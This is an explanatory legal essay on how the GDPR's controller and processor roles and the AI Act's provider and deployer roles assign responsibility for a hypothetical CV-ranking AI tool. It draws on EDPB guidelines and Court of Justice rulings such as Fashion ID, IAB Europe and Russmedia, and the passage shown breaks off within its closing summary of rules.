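# Who answers for an AI model: the GDPR's test of purposes and means compared with contractual labels

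## The parties, the legal roles and what "better" means

Under European Union law, a company's duties over an AI system depend on its legal role, and two laws assign such roles. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has applied since May 2018 to almost anything an organisation does with information about identifiable people, from collecting it to deleting it. The AI Act, a regulation of 2024, treats AI systems more like products and sets rules for those who sell and use them. A company's role under the GDPR depends on what it actually decides about personal data, regardless of how its contracts label it. Its role under the AI Act depends partly on facts and partly on what the vendor writes in its own documents. The difference matters most where one company trains a model and others build on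 it, because several companies then contribute to the same result.

### A CV-ranking tool and the companies behind it

Suppose a retailer receives more job applications than its staff can read, so it subscribes to a tool that ranks CVs. A software firm built the tool on a language model. A third company, the developer, trained that model and supplies it for a fee.

The developer makes the earliest choices. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists them in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*: the kinds and sources of training data, the model's architecture, and the hyperparameters, which are settings that govern how the model learns. The developer also decides how to release the model. In this case it offers a closed-access model, which others can use only through the developer's service, without access to the weights (the learned numbers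 that make up the model). If it had released an open-weight model, the software firm could download the weights and run the model itself.

The software firm picks the model and writes its standing instructions, which describe a good candidate. It may also fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as past hiring decisions. It decides whether the retailer sees a score, a full ranking or a shortlist with everyone else hidden. It also writes the manual, which has legal weight because the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its own documents.

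The retailer decides to rank applicants by machine, and it chooses which CVs go in, how long to keep them, and what happens to the lowest-ranked applicants. A bad ranking does an applicant little harm if a recruiter reads every application anyway, but if the retailer automatically rejects everyone below fiftieth place, the ranking itself determines who is rejected.

Suppose the tool marks down people with long gaps in employment, and many of them are women who took time off to raise children. The cause could be a pattern in the developer's training text, the software firm's fine-tuning examples, or the retailer's cut-off. The AI Act at first gave only providers of high-risk systems a special legal basis for using sensitive data to find and correct bias. The amending act of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), extended it to other companies,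 including those that only use such systems, on the ground that harmful biases "could also result from the actions of the deployers".

Real chains are usually longer than three companies. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), part of a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, describes several. If a cloud company hosts the developer's model, the software firm has a contract with the cloud company and perhaps none with the developer. Microsoft sells the assistant Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT model. A seller in that position may lack full information about the model inside its product. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with some autonomy, may call a search engine, and the search company may not know that its results feed a high-risk system.

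### Five roles and what hangs on them

The table describes the five roles in plain words and gives examples of each role's duties. The GDPR entries follow the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The AI Act entries follow the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and, for deployers, the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

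| Role | Law | Who holds it | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | GDPR | Whoever determines why and how to process personal data | Have a lawful ground and be able to prove compliance; report a risky data breach to the regulator, within 72 hours where feasible |
| Joint controllers | GDPR | Two or more parties that determine this together, not necessarily with equal responsibility | Agree openly who does what; answer to the people concerned, who may turn to any of them whatever the agreement provides |
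| Processor | GDPR | Whoever processes personal data on a controller's behalf | Act only on the controller's documented instructions; tell the controller of a breach without undue delay |
| Provider | AI Act | Whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts the system into service under its own name | For a high-risk system: keep technical documentation for ten years; correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules |
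| Deployer | AI Act | An organisation or person using an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity | For a high-risk system: follow the instructions for use; assign competent people to oversee it |

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many different tasks and that others can build into many systems. On a first reading, the developer in the example is the provider of a general-purpose model and the controller of any personal data it trained the model on. The software firm is the provider of the ranking tool and the retailer's processor. The retailer is a deployer and the controller of its applicants' data.

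The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national data protection authorities, stresses in its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) that a company can be a controller for one operation and a processor for another. If the software firm ranks CVs for the retailer and then keeps them to improve its product for other customers, it is deciding for itself what to use them for, so the GDPR makes it a controller for that second use.

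The two sets of roles differ because they have different origins. RTR, an Austrian regulator, points out that the AI Act's drafters drew on EU product law, where much depends on whose name is on the product and what the instructions allow. The Act also has roles for importers, distributors, product manufacturers and authorised representatives. The applicant is an "affected person", which is not one of the Act's operator roles.

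A party's role under the GDPR affects its liability and the fines it faces. Anyone who suffers damage from unlawful processing can claim compensation from any controller involved. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. Breaches of the basic principles and of people's rights over their data, which are mostly the controller's responsibility, carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most of the processor's own duties, the maximums are half those amounts.

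Some of the AI Act's duties do not apply yet. Annex III lists recruitment among the Act's high-risk uses, and the deployer's duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The recitals on EUR-Lex attribute the delay to late technical standards and national preparations. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the duties on general-purpose models already apply. So an applicant whom the tool ranks last in December 2026 can rely on the GDPR's roles but on few of the AI Act's.

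### Deciding by facts or by a clause

A functional test assigns a role by what a party decides or does. A contractual label is a role that the parties, usually the vendor, write into their contract. According to the EDPB, the functional test prevails under the GDPR because a role follows from a company's actual activities and "as such is not negotiable". A label still counts as evidence, and a regulator can follow it if nobody has reason to doubt that the contract matches reality.

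Vendors have an innocent reason to write labels, because the GDPR requires a written contract, often called a data processing agreement, between every controller and its processor. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), an overview that first appeared in 2019, explains that companies must vet their service providers and limit by contract what those providers do with data, so the providers come under pressure from their own customers to comply. A vendor with thousands of customers will respond with one standard document. The EDPB does not object to this in itself. In its example, a cloud storage company with take-it-or-leave-it terms remains a processor as long as it stores the data only for its customers and on their instructions.

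A vendor may also choose a label out of self-interest. The processor label narrows its liability for damages and leaves the customer to find a lawful ground, answer applicants who ask what happened to their data, and carry out an impact assessment before any high-risk processing. But a processor may not use the data for its own purposes, so a vendor that wants to train its next model on customers' CVs has a motive to call itself a controller for that use and a processor for the rest. Under the AI Act, a vendor has a similar motive to exclude recruitment in its product documents, because the exclusion can help shift the provider's duties onto a customer who uses the system for recruitment anyway.

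The customer often cannot bargain over any of this. The ICO observes that downstream companies are often named as the sole controller for their use of a model, although they may lack the expertise or information to understand and influence what it does. When the European guidelines were still a draft, *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020* (McAuley, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) asked for more clarity about technology providers' influence over purposes and means where there is a clear imbalance of power. In the final text, the EDPB takes the view that a small controller that freely accepts a large vendor's terms also accepts full responsibility for compliance, so a functional test does not automatically favour the party with less power. The controller may have little real choice, however, if every vendor on the market offers much the same terms.

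### Five criteria for a better allocation

Whether facts allocate responsibility better than labels depends on what one wants from an allocation. Five things seem worth wanting.

1. Duties fall on the party able to prevent the harm. A duty to check training data for skew achieves nothing in the hands of a retailer that cannot see the data.
2. The allocation leaves no gap. For each decision that can hurt an applicant, at least one company has to answer. The search engine that an agent calls at run time is a hard case, because nobody may have a contract with it.
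3. Drafting cannot shift the role. Otherwise the party with the stronger bargaining position will draft its duties away.
4. The parties can predict the result. A firm needs to know before it signs whether it must carry out an impact assessment, and what to insure against.
5. Injured people can obtain redress at reasonable cost. The applicant knows the retailer's name. She probably does not know the software firm's, and she has almost no way of learning which developer's model is underneath.

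Businesses press predictability harder than any other criterion, and their complaints need checking one by one. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) argues that unclear definitions leave businesses "guessing", for example because the Act does not explain whose intention fixes a system's intended purpose. But under the definition in Osborne Clarke's text, the purpose is the one the provider intends, as specified in the provider's own materials. Schnurr gives a better example. Suppliers must give the provider of a high-risk system the information it needs, but the Act barely specifies what that information is, so some suppliers might withhold their products from high-risk uses.

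The criteria can conflict. If a contract cannot override the rule, the parties lose their simplest way of settling the matter in advance. The data protection officers' federation EFDPO welcomed the functional approach because it leaves more room to assess each situation, but this also makes the outcome hard to predict. Making every company in the chain answerable for everything would close all the gaps, but it would also give the retailer duties over training data that it has no means of performing.

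Redress and prevention conflict most directly, because the retailer is the easiest defendant for the applicant to find, while the developer may be best placed to fix the model. The GDPR partly resolves this by letting the injured person recover the whole sum from any one of the controllers or processors responsible for the same damage. Whoever pays can then reclaim the others' shares. She can also sue in the country where she lives, and a company escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. But the company that pays can reclaim money only from companies that were involved in the same processing and are themselves responsible for the damage. If the software firm did exactly what the retailer instructed and broke no duty of its own, the retailer can't reclaim anything from it under the GDPR.

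There is no formula for weighing the criteria against each other, but gaps and redress seem to deserve somewhat more weight than predictability. A company can price uncertainty about its role into a contract or insure against it, while an applicant who never learns that a tool ranked her can do neither. Predictability still matters to her, because a rule so vague that nobody acts on it would not help her either.

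Different kinds of evidence bear on different criteria. Legal texts set out the rule, and court rulings show how judges apply it in disputes. Regulators' guidance shows how the authorities interpret the rule, but it does not bind courts. The ICO's document is a consultation under the UK's own version of the GDPR. Contracts show what roles the parties claim, but not whether those claims are true, which investigations can sometimes establish. Technical studies show who has control in practice, for instance whether a software firm can remove a bias by fine-tuning a model whose training data it has never seen. Such an experiment does not settle who the controller is, but a regulator needs that evidence to identify which party controlled the ranking.

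## What the GDPR's text and guidelines say about purposes and means

Article 4(7) of the GDPR defines the controller as whoever, alone or with others, "determines the purposes and means of the processing of personal data". Neither this definition nor that of a processor in Article 4(8) mentions a contract. A law that sets the purposes and means of some processing may also name the controller. Otherwise, the controller has to be identified from the facts. Guidelines 07/2020, which the EDPB adopted in final form in July 2021, describe how to do this by isolating a single processing operation, finding out who decided its purpose and who decided its essential means, and then checking whether two parties decided together.

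### One operation at a time

Processing means any operation on personal data, so a single AI product involves many. In the CV example, training, fine-tuning, scoring and storage are separate operations. In the EDPB's view, a company that alone decides on an earlier or later operation is the sole controller of that operation. Subscribing to the tool therefore doesn't make the retailer responsible for the developer's training run.

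Processing can be split too finely. The EDPB warns that operations can look disconnected at "micro-level", each with its own purpose, and still form one set at "macro-level", with a joint purpose and jointly defined means. Suppose the retailer hands over five years of hiring decisions, and the software firm fine-tunes the model on them before ranking new applicants. The fine-tuning looks like the firm's own engineering if it is assessed separately, but it is a step in the retailer's recruitment when assessed with the ranking. The EDPB's only guidance on choosing the level is to consider whether the operations share a purpose, although the choice can decide who answers for a bias introduced during fine-tuning.

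### Who decided why

For each operation, the EDPB first asks why the processing is taking place and who decided that it should take place for that purpose. The answer often follows from traditional roles. For instance, an employer is normally the controller of data about its own staff, and much the same reasoning should apply to job applicants.

A company can be a controller without ever seeing the data. The EDPB gives the example of a company that commissions market research, tells the agency what to ask and receives only statistics. The company is the controller because the agency did the work for the company's purpose and on its instructions. If the agency had already collected the data by its own method and only produced statistics from them on request, the agency would be the sole controller and its customer would have no role. A retailer that orders a custom model and specifies whose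 records should go into it resembles the company that commissioned the research. If the retailer instead buys access to a finished model, its position towards the original training is much closer to that of the customer who requests statistics from existing data.

A company that wrongly believes its dataset contains no personal data is still a controller. This matters to any developer that collects text from the web in bulk.

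A processor can never determine the purpose. It may be paid for its service, because payment does not count as a purpose of its own, but the EDPB treats a benefit beyond that payment as a sign of control. A vendor gets such a benefit when it uses customers' CVs to improve its product.

### Essential and non-essential means

The controller must decide the means of processing as well as its purposes. If any technical choice were enough to make a company a controller, almost every IT supplier would be one, so the EDPB distinguishes two kinds of means. Essential means are closely linked to the purpose and scope of the processing: which data are processed, about whom, for how long, and who gets access. Only the controller may decide these. Non-essential means are practical matters, such as the type of hardware or software and the details of security, and the controller can leave them to the processor.

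In the EDPB's payroll example, an employer tells a payroll company whom to pay, how much, by what date and how long to store the records. The payroll company chooses its software and decides which of its staff have access to the data, but it remains a processor. The bank that makes the payments is a controller because it decides for itself which data it needs and how long to keep them.

Applied to the CV tool, the distinction gives roughly these results:

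| Decision | Kind of means | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which past applicants' records enter fine-tuning | Essential | It settles which data the firm processes, and about whom |
| How long the tool keeps CVs and scores | Essential | It settles the duration |
| Whether other employers can see the scores | Essential | It settles who has access |
| Which server runs the model | Non-essential | It is a choice of hardware, though a server outside the EU brings in separate rules on data transfers |
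| How the firm encrypts stored CVs | Non-essential | It is a detail of security |
| Which model reads the CVs | Unclear | It is a choice of software, but it can change every applicant's score |

The distinction fits AI least well in the last row. The four listed questions concern the data, their subjects, their storage and their recipients. None directly covers how a system draws conclusions from the data, which may be what hurts the applicant with a gap in her employment. However, the list can be read as only illustrative. The EDPB also ties essential means to whether processing is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and a scoring method that penalises career breaks clearly bears on that. It therefore seems better to treat the scoring method as an essential means, but a vendor could reasonably argue from the words "hard- or software" that it is a non-essential one.

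Vendors also fix many of the essential means in advance. DIGITALEUROPE, the European trade association for digital technology companies, pointed out in its *Response to EDPB consultation on draft Guidelines* (2020) that retention periods are often an off-the-shelf part of a processor's service. It argued that this alone should not make the vendor a controller.

A vendor may define a service beforehand, but the EDPB requires the controller to receive a detailed description of it and actively approve how the processing works. The vendor can't change the essential elements later without the controller's approval. So if a software firm's standard product keeps CVs for thirty days and a retailer accepts this, the retailer has decided on thirty days. The approval is supposed to be more than a formality. In one of the EDPB's examples, a municipality buys a cloud service for its schools that the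 vendor sells in the same form worldwide. The municipality must still make sure that the vendor follows the municipality's instructions on storage and deletion.

The functional test is less different from a contractual label than it first appears, because accepting a vendor's design counts as a decision, and a customer usually accepts it by agreeing to a contract. A retailer can end up as the controller whether it ticked a box or spent a month negotiating retention periods.

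### When two parties decide together

Two parties are joint controllers of an operation if both take part in determining its purposes and its means. They may do so through a common decision or through what the EDPB, drawing on rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, calls converging decisions. Decisions converge if they complement each other, the processing could not happen without both, and each has a tangible effect on why and how it happens.

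One of the guidelines' examples is close to the CV tool. A recruitment company searches for candidates both in its own database and among the CVs that an employer has received. The EDPB considers the two companies joint controllers of the search, even though they never formally decided anything together, because the recruitment company chose to create the matching service and the employer chose to add its CVs to the database. The recruitment company is the sole controller for the management of its database, and the employer is the sole controller for what follows, such as interviews and contracts.

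By that reasoning, a modest change in the product could change the software firm's role. The firm is a processor if it ranks the retailer's applicants for a fee and does nothing else with their CVs, but if it pools CVs from all its customers so that each gets better matches, its role comes close to the recruitment company's.

The EDPB also thinks that a company's choice to use another company's tool for its own purposes "will likely amount to a joint decision on the means". Joint control also requires a joint decision on the purposes, so a supplier that processes the data with no purpose of its own is still a processor. Companies that handle the same data for separate purposes are separate controllers, as when a travel agency passes a booking to an airline and a hotel. If the three build a common booking platform and agree which data it stores and who can see them, they become joint controllers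 of the platform.

A party that accepts someone else's design for processing data can be a controller or a processor, depending on whose purpose the processing serves. A customer that accepts a cloud vendor's fixed service remains the controller, because the processing serves the customer's business. In the EDPB's clinical trial example, a doctor or clinic that only accepts a university's study protocol is a processor, because the study is the university's. If they had drafted the protocol together, they could be joint controllers.

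Article 26 requires joint controllers to make an agreement. It needs no particular form, but they must make its essence available to the people whose data they process. The EDPB recommends a binding document, which lets one company hold the other liable for failing to perform tasks it took on. Neither the applicant nor a data protection authority has to accept how the agreement divides responsibilities. If one party is so powerful that the two can't reach a sensible agreement, both remain joint controllers with their full obligations.

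### What a contract proves

A contract is often the best available evidence of who decides, even when it names no controller. A clause that calls the vendor a processor is weak evidence by itself. An authority can learn much more from a clause that lets the vendor keep customers' inputs to improve its services, because this shows that the vendor has a purpose of its own. If a contract contains both clauses, the permission to keep inputs undermines the processor label.

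The EDPB wants data processing agreements to contain concrete instructions instead of repeating the GDPR's wording. A company does not become a controller or processor because an agreement wrongly calls it one. Two companies can also be controller and processor with nothing in writing, though both then break the GDPR's rule on written contracts, and a data protection authority can fine either.

### When a processor oversteps, and who pays

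Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the GDPR by determining the purposes and means of some processing is treated as the controller of that processing. In the EDPB's example, a marketing company receives a client's customer database to advertise the client's products and then also uses it to develop its own business. Although the company is a processor under the contract, it is a controller for the added use, which infringes the GDPR.

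If the contract instead explicitly allows the vendor a use of its own, such as training its next model on CVs supplied by its customers, the vendor is a controller for that use from the start, without any need to apply Article 28(10). But permission in a contract does not make the use lawful. The EDPB notes that a controller needs a legal ground for each disclosure to another controller, and must check that the new use is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. The retailer would have to explain why applicants for a shop job should have expected their CVs to be used to train a language model.

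Suppose the retailer instructed the software firm to remove employment dates before scoring, and the firm failed to do so. The retailer then unlawfully rejected everyone below fiftieth place without any human review. A court puts one applicant's damage at €6,000 and holds the retailer two-thirds responsible and the firm one-third. Under Article 82(4) of the GDPR, each is liable to her for the whole €6,000. If she collects it from the retailer, Article 82(5) lets the retailer recover €2,000 from the firm. If the firm has gone bankrupt, the retailer, not the applicant, bears the €2,000 loss.

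Only companies involved in the same processing share liability for compensation, so isolating the operation, the first step of the test, also limits who pays. A developer that runs the model on its own servers handles the CVs and is therefore involved, normally as a sub-processor (a processor engaged by another processor). But a processor is liable only if it breaches its duties or instructions, and a model that learned during training to mark down career gaps does not obviously involve such a breach. The EDPB adds that the software firm remains fully liable to the retailer if the sub-processor fails to meet its data protection obligations.

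### What falls outside the test

The GDPR assigns roles only for the processing of personal data. If a company uses a language model to plan its warehouses from anonymous stock figures, the GDPR gives nobody a role, even if the plan fails badly. The same applies when a model writes faulty code without using personal data. Ranking job applicants always involves personal data, so this limit matters less in recruitment than in many other uses of AI.

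There is also a gap for companies that only supply software, because someone who processes no personal data on another's behalf can't be a processor. In an EDPB example, an outside specialist who fixes a bug and may see personal data by accident is neither a processor nor a controller.

A controller needs no access to the data, so a supplier could in principle be one if it took part in deciding why its customers process data. Selling a licence would not be enough, because the EDPB does not regard a commercial benefit alone as a purpose of processing.

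Recital 78 of the GDPR addresses product makers but only encourages them to take data protection into account when they design their products. Recitals explain a law and create no duties of their own. Under Article 25, the binding duty to build data protection into processing falls on controllers.

Oddly, an AI developer's duties for the ranking depend on who runs the model. If the developer hosts it, it has at least a processor's duties. If it releases the same model as open weights and the software firm runs it, the developer has no role under the GDPR in the ranking, although its training choices influence each score just as much. It remains the controller of any personal data it used in training, but that doesn't help a rejected applicant whose data were never in the training set. The GDPR leaves the retailer to apply pressure through its choice of vendor. The EDPB tells controllers to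 check whether a service gives them enough control before they entrust data to it, which is good advice for a retailer with several vendors to choose from.

### What industry and academics wanted changed

Respondents to the 2020 public consultation on the draft guidelines disagreed about how much weight contracts deserve. DIGITALEUROPE argued that the GDPR encourages companies to set out their roles in contracts, and that in most cases those contracts reflect the facts. It asked the EDPB to explain when an authority might override such contracts. McAuley and colleagues were worried about contracts in which one side can dictate the terms.

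DIGITALEUROPE's account of contract negotiations somewhat supports that worry. It reported that parties often try to pass on liability by negotiating a role and then attaching tasks that may not belong to it. It also reported that companies rarely use joint control because they would have to negotiate how to divide the duties. The association gave no figures, but its admission that parties use roles to shift liability deserves some weight because it was arguing for more reliance on contracts.

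Neither side opposed a functional test. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the roles read in a "strictly functional manner" and objected to the draft's broad reading of "controller". It argued that a broad reading had made sense under the older directive, when authorities needed to find a controller to enforce the law, but that the GDPR now places duties on processors too. It also feared that the idea of converging decisions could make companies joint controllers even if they did not know of each other's purposes.

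In the final text, the EDPB kept the broad reading and converging decisions, but added that a broad concept of controller should not diminish the role of the processor. As DIGITALEUROPE had hoped, it maintained that a vendor does not become a controller merely by writing the contract. But a vendor can't change its data processing terms just by publishing the new version on its website. It must notify the controller directly and obtain approval, whereas DIGITALEUROPE had wanted the controller's silence to be enough. Authorities may override a contract when they have reason to doubt that it matches reality, but the EDPB did not list specific circumstances.

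McAuley and colleagues and DIGITALEUROPE held similar views on how joint controllers should handle people's requests. McAuley and colleagues wanted the agreement between the controllers to affect how they handle requests, as long as this put no extra burden on the person asking. DIGITALEUROPE thought it logical to direct people to whichever company could deal with the request. The EDPB did not accept that people must use the designated contact, and recommended that the companies forward requests to each other. This sensibly puts people's access to redress ahead of administrative neatness, since an applicant can't be expected to know how the companies divided the work.

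### The pending amendments

The GDPR's 2016 definitions are still in force, although the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament can begin once the Parliament has settled its own position.

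The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would amend fourteen of the GDPR's articles. White's account of the October position mentions no change to the definitions of controller or processor. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, lists no such change among the major proposals that member states had dropped by March. Both accounts are selective, so although they make a rewrite of the roles unlikely, they don't rule out smaller edits.

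The Commission's plan would have affected the roles indirectly, by narrowing what counts as personal data. Under its proposed recital 27, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), information would not have been personal for a company with no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. Such a company would in principle have fallen outside the GDPR. If the software firm replaced applicants' names with codes before sending CVs to the developer, the developer could have argued that it had no role under the GDPR, whatever it decided about the data.

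White reports that the member states have kept the existing definition of personal data. The argument over that definition could return in another form, because the Council of the EU, in a replacement recital in its March papers, asked the EDPB for criteria on when coded data may stop being personal for certain companies. Any developer that relied on such criteria would have difficulty with CVs, since a dated list of employers and schools can identify a person without a name.

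## What the Court of Justice has decided about control and joint control

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can settle what "controller" means, while the EDPB can only advise. The Court does so when a national court pauses a case to ask it a question about EU law. The national court then decides the case, and the Court's answer also binds any other national court that faces a similar issue. In six such rulings between June 2018 and December 2025, the Court considered the roles of a company with a Facebook page, a religious community, an online clothes shop, a public health agency, an advertising association and an online marketplace. None of these cases involved an AI model, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

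The three oldest rulings interpret the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. They are still relevant because the GDPR kept, almost word for word, the directive's definition of a controller, which the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes in *Unabhängiges Landeszentrum für Datenschutz Schleswig-Holstein v Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein GmbH* (2018).

### Customers who accepted a platform's terms

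Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education company, advertised its courses on a Facebook fan page. Facebook stored a cookie on the device of anyone who opened the page, a small file with a unique code that stayed active for two years. Facebook used the data to give the company free, anonymous statistics about its visitors, on terms the company could not negotiate. In November 2011, the regional data protection authority ordered the company to deactivate the page because neither the company nor Facebook had told visitors about the cookies. The company objected that it had not commissioned the processing and could not influence it, and that the authority should have acted against Facebook instead.

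The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in case C-210/16. According to its press release *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), the company helped to determine the purposes and means of the processing by setting parameters for the statistics. It could request the processing of data on its audience's age, relationships, occupations, shopping habits and location, and use the results to decide where to make special offers. Using someone else's platform did not release it from its own duties.

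The Court also said in this ruling that merely using a social network does not make a user jointly responsible for what the network does with data. Wirtschaftsakademie had gone further by opening a page that let Facebook place cookies on other people's devices, including those of people without a Facebook account, and by using the results in its business.

A year later, the Court dealt with the case of Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website but had configured nothing. As the barristers' chambers 5RB explains in *Fashion ID GmbH & Co. KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV*, the button sent each visitor's IP address and browser data to Facebook, whether or not the visitor clicked it, was a Facebook member or knew about the transfer. A consumer association sued to stop this.

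In case C-40/17, the Court held that a shop that had embedded Facebook's "Like" button on its website could be a joint controller with Facebook. Embedding the button made the transfer of data possible, and the shop did it for its own commercial benefit, because the button could make its products more visible on Facebook. But the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The operator of a website that features a Facebook ‘Like’ button* (2019) limits this joint control to the collection of the data and their transmission to Facebook. In principle, the shop was not a controller of anything Facebook later did with the data on its own. The shop had to inform visitors only about the collection and transmission and, where the law required consent, obtain it only for those two operations.

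Compared with the fan page ruling, *Fashion ID* made it easier to become a joint controller but reduced what the role covers. The shop made only one relevant decision, to add the button to its pages.

### Organisers who did not handle the data

In Case C-25/17, from Finland, Jehovah's Witnesses who preached from door to door took notes about the people they visited, for use on later visits. The members chose what to write down. According to training slides by the Belgian lawyer Olivier Belleflamme, *Roles and responsibilities of data controllers and data processors* (2025), the community was a joint controller with its members because it organised and encouraged the preaching for which they took the notes. The Court did not require proof that the community had seen the notes or given written instructions about them.

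The Lithuanian case, C-683/21, is closer to ordinary software procurement. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the National Public Health Centre asked a company to build an app for monitoring people who might carry the virus. The Centre specified the app's questions and gave the company design information, but the two never signed a contract for the app, and the Centre never acquired it. The company made the app available to the public anyway. The Lithuanian data protection authority fined both.

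The Centre argued that it was not a controller. The Court replied in December 2023 that an organisation can be a controller if it commissions an app for its own objectives and takes part in deciding how the app will process data. The Centre would be a controller even though it had processed no data itself, unless it had expressly objected before the app became available to the public. The Court left the Lithuanian court to check whether it had.

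The app's privacy policy named the Centre as the controller. The Court held that this could count as evidence only if the Centre had agreed to it, expressly or tacitly. A software company therefore cannot make its customer a controller by naming it in a document the customer never approved. But tacit agreement is easy to establish. For example, a retailer that leaves a vendor's privacy notice on its careers page for two years would find it hard to deny that it agreed.

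IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, was even further from the data. It wrote a standard for recording whether internet users accept or refuse the use of their data for advertising. Websites and advertising companies that follow the standard store each user's answer as a coded text called a TC String and share it. The Court's Fourth Chamber ruled on the standard in March 2024, in case C-604/22, and read both "personal data" and "joint controllers" broadly, as Tatiana Rabinovich reports in *CJEU on the application of the GDPR*.

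IAB Europe had decided what a TC String contains and how its members must handle it. It also had its own purpose, to help its members buy and sell advertising space. LexBlog's *EU Court of Justice confirms earlier case law on broad interpretation* (2024) notes that the Court gave particular weight to the association's power to suspend members who broke the rules. A suspended member could no longer take part in the system, so the standard was more than a recommendation. The Court found the association a joint controller for the recording of users' preferences, although it had no direct access to the data its members processed. Its joint responsibility did not automatically extend to what other companies later did with those preferences, such as choosing which adverts to show. Belleflamme reports that a Belgian appeal court upheld the association's fine in May 2025.

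### How Russmedia's own terms counted against it

In August 2018, an anonymous user placed an advert on publi24.ro, a Romanian online marketplace run by Russmedia. The advert falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it. A court of first instance awarded her €7,000. An appeal court overturned the award because Russmedia had only hosted the advert, and she then appealed.

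Russmedia described its role as purely technical. In its terms of use, it disclaimed ownership of users' adverts but reserved the right to copy, distribute, modify and translate them, pass them to partners, and delete them at any time without a valid reason.

The Court ruled on 2 December 2025, in case C-492/23, that Russmedia and the anonymous advertiser were joint controllers of the advert's publication. The full judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *X mod Russmedia Digital SRL, Inform Media Press SRL* (2025), uses Russmedia's terms to answer two separate questions, one of which is whether the company had a purpose of its own, as every controller must. The Court noted that the terms gave Russmedia great freedom to exploit the adverts. It concluded that the company did not publish them solely on the advertisers' behalf, because it processed the data and could exploit that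 data for its own advertising and commercial purposes.

The Court also considered whether the company influenced the means. It treated the reserved rights as indications of decisive influence and looked at the design of the site. An operator takes part in determining the essential means if it sets the audience for adverts, their presentation, how long they stay online, or the headings and classification that organise them.

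The Court relied on Russmedia's right to sell or reuse the woman's photographs, without finding that it had ever done so. That right was enough, at least for a company whose business was publishing adverts for profit. This is somewhat harsh, because any website needs permission to copy and display what its users upload, and lawyers tend to draft such permissions broadly. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *CJEU’s Russmedia decision*, calls Russmedia's terms "rather standard". But a right to pass adverts to partners goes beyond what a company needs to host them, so the Court's inference had some basis.

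Russmedia did not share the advertiser's aim of harming the woman, but the Court described the purpose more generally, as making the data in the advert available to internet users in order to exploit the publication. The Court also criticised Russmedia for allowing anonymous adverts, which made it easier to publish someone's data without consent. A company can therefore be a joint controller with a person whose aims it would have rejected had it known about them.

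Bird & Bird doubts that more modest terms would have been enough for Russmedia to avoid this, given the Court's other arguments. Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, finds the point unclear in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (2025), because the Court seems to list its criteria as alternatives, any one of which might be enough. That is plausible for the criteria about means, such as presentation or duration, but less so for purposes, because the Court repeated that a controller must exert influence "for his or her own purposes". An operator that reserved no right to exploit the adverts and earned only a fixed hosting fee from them would have a much better case.

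The ruling also suggests that the test's results are hard to predict. The Advocate General, who advises the Court by proposing a solution before the judges decide, thought that the marketplace was only a processor of the data in its users' adverts. The judges applied the same test to the same facts and gave the marketplace a different role, so a company's own lawyers can't be very confident about which role a court would assign.

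According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-492/23*, such an operator must identify adverts with sensitive data before it publishes them, and check whether the advertiser is the person they describe. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse to publish unless the advertiser can show that the person described explicitly consented or that another exception applies. It must also take security measures to stop other sites from copying such adverts unlawfully. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) adds that the operator can't avoid these duties by relying on the EU's liability exemption for hosting services.

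Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. The German technology news site heise online argues in *The Russmedia ruling of the ECJ* that the Court's reasoning could make any host responsible. A commentary on LexBlog reads the ruling more narrowly, because the Court stressed how sensitive the data were and examined in detail how this marketplace operated. The narrower reading fits the duties the Court imposed, since the Court tied the checks before publication to sensitive data. It fits less well with the Court's reasons for calling Russmedia a controller, which would apply equally to an advert for a used car that included the seller's name. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CJEU’s Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR*, sees the judgment as a consistent combination of older principles, with no fundamentally new ones.

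### Four rules from the six cases

A company can be a joint controller without access to the data. Wirtschaftsakademie received only anonymous statistics, and IAB Europe had no direct access to its members' data. The Court of Justice repeated the rule in *Russmedia*, although Russmedia did hold the adverts. A retailer that sees only a shortlist of ten names can therefore be a controller of all two thousand applicants' data. Likewise, a developer can be a controller even if its staff never see a CV.

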